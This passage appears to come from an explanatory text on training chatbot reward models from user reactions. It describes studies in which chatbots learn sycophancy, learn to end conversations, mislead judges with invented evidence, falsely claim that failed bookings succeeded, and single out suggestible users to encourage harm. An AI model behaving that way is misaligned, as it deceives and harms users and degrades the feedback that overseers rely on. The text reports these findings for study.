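None of these remedies gives the reward model any information about the new generator's outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) measured how quickly old feedback can become useless. They trained a language model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing each proposal would have required an expensive training run, so another language model used the results of 100 real experiments to predict the gain, and its predictions served as the reward. The predictor had the same role as a reward model, although no human verdicts were involved.

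The researchers tested the predictor by having it pick which of two new proposals would work better. It was right 72 per cent of the time after 16 training steps, but only 37 per cent of the time after 128, which is worse than guessing. The predictor was the same throughout, so the drop came from changes in the proposals.

For example, the predictor rated a certain change to a training procedure as likely to help, but the change made the model worse. This type of change then grew from 30 to 79 per cent of the proposals for that family of models by step 64.

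In another version, Lin and colleagues paused training several times, ran real experiments on the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the results to the predictor's input text. After 128 steps, this predictor was still right 61 per cent of the time. The share of the harmful change fell to 8 per cent after the first update.

The choice of experiments mattered as much as their number. The researchers compared three ways of using 100 extra experiments and measured the average real improvement in the models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

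| Extra experiments | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| On the current proposals with the highest predicted gains | 17.06 |
| On random current proposals | 10.84 |
| On proposals chosen at random before training began | 14.76 |

Testing random current proposals did worse than collecting all the extra results in advance, so fresh feedback is not always better. Lin and colleagues think random tests can miss the overestimated proposals that training is about to reinforce.

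A developer with good/bad labels could do the same by showing people the outputs that the current reward model scores highest, then retraining the reward model before the next round. *HERO* (2024) brings human feedback into the training of a diffusion model in a related way, using DDPO's update rule. The developer should also keep the earlier labels, because labels for the highest-scoring outputs alone would give a one-sided picture of the generator. Labellers also need to look for the right faults, since those who favour copied sentences, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did, will favour them in every new batch.

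## Users' thumbs and hearts as a training signal

A company with a popular chatbot can collect new labels every day without hiring judges, because some users tap a thumb or a heart on the replies they read. The company can train a reward model on these taps just as it would on hired judges' good/bad labels. But users choose when to react and what a reaction means, so the reward model may learn to predict something other than whether a reply is good.

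### What a missing heart means

Unlike hired judges, users don't label every output on a list or follow written instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of its messages. A heart may mean that the answer was correct, that the tone was kind or that the user is leaving in a good mood.

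A reply with no reaction is harder to interpret. In a million replies, about 1,000 have a heart. If users liked half of all the replies, about 499,000 that they liked have no heart. Machine-learning researchers call such data positive-unlabelled, because it consists of a few confirmed positives and many unlabelled examples, some good and some bad. The 2022 study of chatbots that search the internet avoided this problem by paying workers to label every reply.

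If people put hearts only on replies they like, the chance of a heart is a product of two probabilities:

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user taps the heart, given that they like it)

Hearts would rank replies correctly, however rare they were, if users were equally likely to tap the heart on any reply they liked. In practice, that likelihood varies from reply to reply. Suppose users like 90 per cent of the chatbot's factual answers and tap the heart on one in 2,000 of those they like. They like 60 per cent of its warm goodbyes and tap the heart on one in 200 of those. The heart rates are then 0.045 per cent for the answers and 0.3 per cent for the goodbyes. A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will score a goodbye almost seven times as high as a factual answer, although users like the answers more often.

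Han and colleagues label every reply without a heart as 0, which is accurate for predicting hearts but doesn't mean the reply was bad. *WildReward* (2026) instead trains reward models on what users write next. Its labelling guide treats a message such as "Okay, next question" as neutral or unclear, and lets the labeller judge the quality of the reply itself. Leaving replies that got no reaction out of the training data avoids labelling good ones as bad, but the developer then needs another source of bad examples, such as complaints or thumbs-down.

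### Predicting hearts on Meta AI

Han and colleagues at Meta argue that hired judges follow the developer's guidelines, which may not match what users want. Hearts come from users themselves and concern their own conversations.

They chose hearts over thumbs after checking which reaction best predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8 per cent higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7 per cent lower. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but it doesn't show that earning a heart makes someone return, since people who like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

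The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3. It took as input up to ten turns of a conversation, the user's latest message and the reply, and estimated the probability that the reply would get a heart. The researchers trained it with cross-entropy on a million examples and, because hearts are rare, raised the share with a heart from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an 85 per cent chance of scoring a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one. It may owe some of this success to recognising friendly conversations, just as a good/bad classifier can learn which inputs are easy. Han and colleagues studied this problem using a public set of comparison labels, keeping one reply from each pair and labelling it good if the judge had preferred it and bad if not. A classifier trained on these single replies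 was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on the full pairs. However, half of these labels were good and none were missing, so learning from hearts is harder.

The best evidence for hearts comes from live tests. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts when they tried it. Meta can therefore estimate whether a new version will earn more hearts before releasing it.

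Averaging over 10,000 prompts cancels out many errors on individual replies, so the reward model may judge single replies poorly despite this correlation. Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Raising the share of hearts in the training data also raises the reward model's scores. Suppose the developer starts with a million real replies, of which 1,000 have a heart. To make hearts 10 per cent of the data, the developer can keep all 1,000 replies with a heart and 9,000 of the others, or one in 111. The developer can instead keep every reply and copy those with a heart until they make up 10 per cent.

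A score of 0.5 means that, among similar replies in the rebalanced data, there is one without a heart for every one with a heart. In real use there are 111 without a heart for every one with a heart, so the true chance is 1/112, or about 0.9 per cent. In general,

true odds = odds from the rebalanced model / 111

where the odds are p/(1 − p).

| Score from the rebalanced model | True chance of a heart (%) |
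|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 |

The correction can change how chatbots rank on average, but not how individual replies rank, because a higher score always means a higher true chance of a heart. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.5 on every reply, and another scores 0.9 on half of its replies and 0.05 on the rest. The first has the higher average score, 0.5 against 0.475, but users would put a heart on about 0.9 per cent of the first chatbot's replies and 3.8 per cent of the second's. Han and colleagues describe no correction for the rebalancing, although the high correlation suggests that the omission did little harm to their comparison of the ten versions.

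The correction's effect on fine-tuning depends on whether the reward is the raw score before the sigmoid or the probability after it. For the raw score, the correction only subtracts a constant, ln 111 (about 4.7), which doesn't change the ideal solution. For the probability, it shrinks the gap between scores of 0.5 and 0.9 from 0.4 to 0.066, so the same β would give a much weaker push towards hearts.

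### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. At each step the generator wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made that reply more probable. They limited the change to the model with a KL penalty. The three versions in the table differ only in the weight on hearts, and users sent each one at least a million prompts.

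| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate compared with the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (%) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Replies containing "bye" (%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is 7 to 187 hearts. This interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

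Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. But the helpfulness model learnt from comparisons, so differences between its scores are more informative than percentage changes. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that a judge would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 per cent of the time. For the moderate version the figure is 52 per cent.

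The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Fine-tuning on this data taught the chatbot to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye after every message when a user typed gibberish.

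Yet the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If replies with "bye" were still twice as likely to earn a heart, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase the heart rate by only about 2 per cent, whereas the actual increase was 28 per cent. More visibly, the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

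Users also tend not to put hearts on refusals, so the reward model gave some correct refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to limit the problem. To address the goodbyes, they suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. Their live results cover hearts but not whether users came back, so it is unclear whether the extra hearts reflect a better service.

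### ChatGPT's thumbs in April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with users' thumbs. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

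OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, said that the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the thumbs-based reward had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

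Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the combined update did well on the usual automatic tests. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of users liked the new version in a live trial, and OpenAI decided to release it.

That trial could not be an independent check, because OpenAI's live trials measure thumbs, along with users' preferences between replies and how much they use the chatbot. If training on thumbs makes a chatbot more flattering and users reward flattery, the trial will show an improvement too. Han and colleagues' live test has the same limitation, since it counted hearts, which the model had been trained to increase.

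OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the results of the live trial are good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs and left the other changes in place, so we don't know how much the thumbs contributed to the flattery. Outside critics said OpenAI had failed to test for one of the most likely problems and had then overruled the experts who noticed something wrong. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs as a reward, and that outsiders had too little information to tell how training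 had produced the flattery.

### Four biases in users' reactions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from another group at Meta, reports similar problems with thumbs. The group developed chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Hired annotators compared replies, and a reward model trained on these comparisons supplied the main reward. The group also trained classifiers to predict thumbs, hearts, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes.

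In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. Users' behaviour therefore carried useful information. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reward the final answer. The classifier therefore favours a long answer over a question that might be needed first.
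- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can lower its loss by recognising the use without judging the reply.
- The classifier pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

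The first two biases fit Han and colleagues' results, in which training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions and increased the number of goodbyes. These two biases affect the choice between replies to the same message. The other two matter mostly when a developer compares scores across conversations, for example to decide which conversations to train on.

Nie and colleagues also describe a failed version of the chatbot, V12. A reward model scored V12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on conversations from internal testing. In a seven-day live test, one measure of users' engagement hardly changed and another fell by 2.9 per cent. V12 also used far more emojis than most versions. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They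 now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning and regard 60 per cent as ideal.

They do not say that V12 was trained directly on predicted thumbs, so its failure is evidence about reward models in general. Because of this failure and the four biases, they use predicted user reactions only to choose training examples. The generator writes several replies to a message, and the main reward model scores them. Predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up and continue the conversation also affect the ranking. The top-ranked reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough.

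Keeping only the highest-scoring of k replies limits how far a faulty score can move the generator, because no reply can become more than k times as probable as before. This limit applies only to a single round. Han and colleagues picked the best of four replies over roughly 10,000 training steps, and their chatbot still learnt to say goodbye too often. The protection therefore depends on how often the developer repeats the selection and how much weight users' reactions have in it.

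Nie and colleagues measured success by how much people used the chatbots, and seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on this measure. Usage is a sensible metric for a company that sells entertainment, but it would not show whether a character kept people talking by flattering them.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Even careful judges can reward a wrong answer if they cannot check it properly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs.

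For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements of answers and arguments that people made without a time limit. The other was trained on comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

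New judges then evaluated outputs from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the passages were about 5,000 tokens long. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before (%) | Wrong outputs approved after (%) |
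|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judges | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena users | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The fine-tuned model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The judges had not become careless, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the fine-tuned model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

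When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct outputs and misled the judges far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from fine-tuning. The models are small by today's standards, and judges with more time would probably have caught more errors. But users who tap a thumb aren't paid for accuracy and may spend much less than three minutes checking a reply.

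### Singling out suggestible users

Users also reveal more about themselves to a chatbot than hired judges do, because they describe their problems, opinions and plans before they react, whereas a judge usually sees an output on its own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs could teach a chatbot to use this information against some users.

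All their users were simulated. In each round, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters talked to them, and another language model supplied thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method that needs no reward model, and repeated the process. They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learnt to encourage them.
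- Users who wanted to book something could not see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learnt to claim success or to talk them out of the booking.
- Users who were unsure about a harmful action rewarded the chatbot more if they went ahead and had a good experience. The chatbot learnt to leave out the risks.
- Users with strong political opinions rewarded agreement. The chatbot learnt to agree even with extreme views.

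The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had already received safety training and at first behaved well in most of the conversations. It also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2 per cent of the users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learnt to recognise these suggestible users from their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible, and gave the others appropriate advice. This behaviour is easy to miss, because someone who reads 20 random conversations has a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a suggestible user. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this chatbot scored about the same as the original.

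Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. Using another language model to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it then learnt to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

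The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real users would reward it. It does show that a small minority may be enough to teach a chatbot that behaviour. A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product a few months later, with the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI did not report that the chatbot had singled out particular users.

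### Polite thanks for a failure

Many users thank an assistant for trying even when it has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a small language model learns from such reactions. The 600-million-parameter model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp measured its progress on held-out shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

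When training used the shop's own record of success to judge attempts, the model's score rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose at first but had fallen to 27 by day 14. Kongsilp therefore trained a separate classifier to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. The classifier's input was the user's request, next move and words, but not what the model had done. Its output was yes, no or unclear. Silence counted as unclear, and unclear reactions were not used to train the model.

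One version of the classifier counted polite thanks as success. For example, it gave the top score when a simulated shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. In three of five runs, one to three such errors on the first night trained the model to stop buying anything, and the model's score fell to 3 or below and never recovered.

Kongsilp then had the classifier first decide whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result and, if so, whether it was good or bad. On recorded reactions, the classifier mistook 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8 per cent. It also accepted fewer plain approvals, 59 per cent compared with 70 per cent before. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their training examples were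 failures. They had only about two new examples a day, but Kongsilp does not know whether this caused the decline.

A second experiment used simulated customer service, where the customer could not see whether the assistant had changed a booking or an order. Customers sincerely thanked the assistant for tasks it had not completed, and the classifier correctly identified their thanks. As a result, 80 per cent of the training examples were failures. Over 30 days, a model with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23 per cent of test tasks to completing 4 per cent. Training on true successes also lowered the completion rate, to 13 per cent, so bad feedback does not explain the whole decline. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance.

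These users were simulated too, and real people may be more or less polite. Still, the experiment separates two possible causes of a missing or misleading thumb. A better classifier can learn to tell courtesy from approval, but it cannot recover information the user never had. Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. At eBay, search clicks had likewise proved more useful than star ratings. But a returned product may arrive weeks after the reply that caused the purchase, and the developer then has to work out which reply that was.
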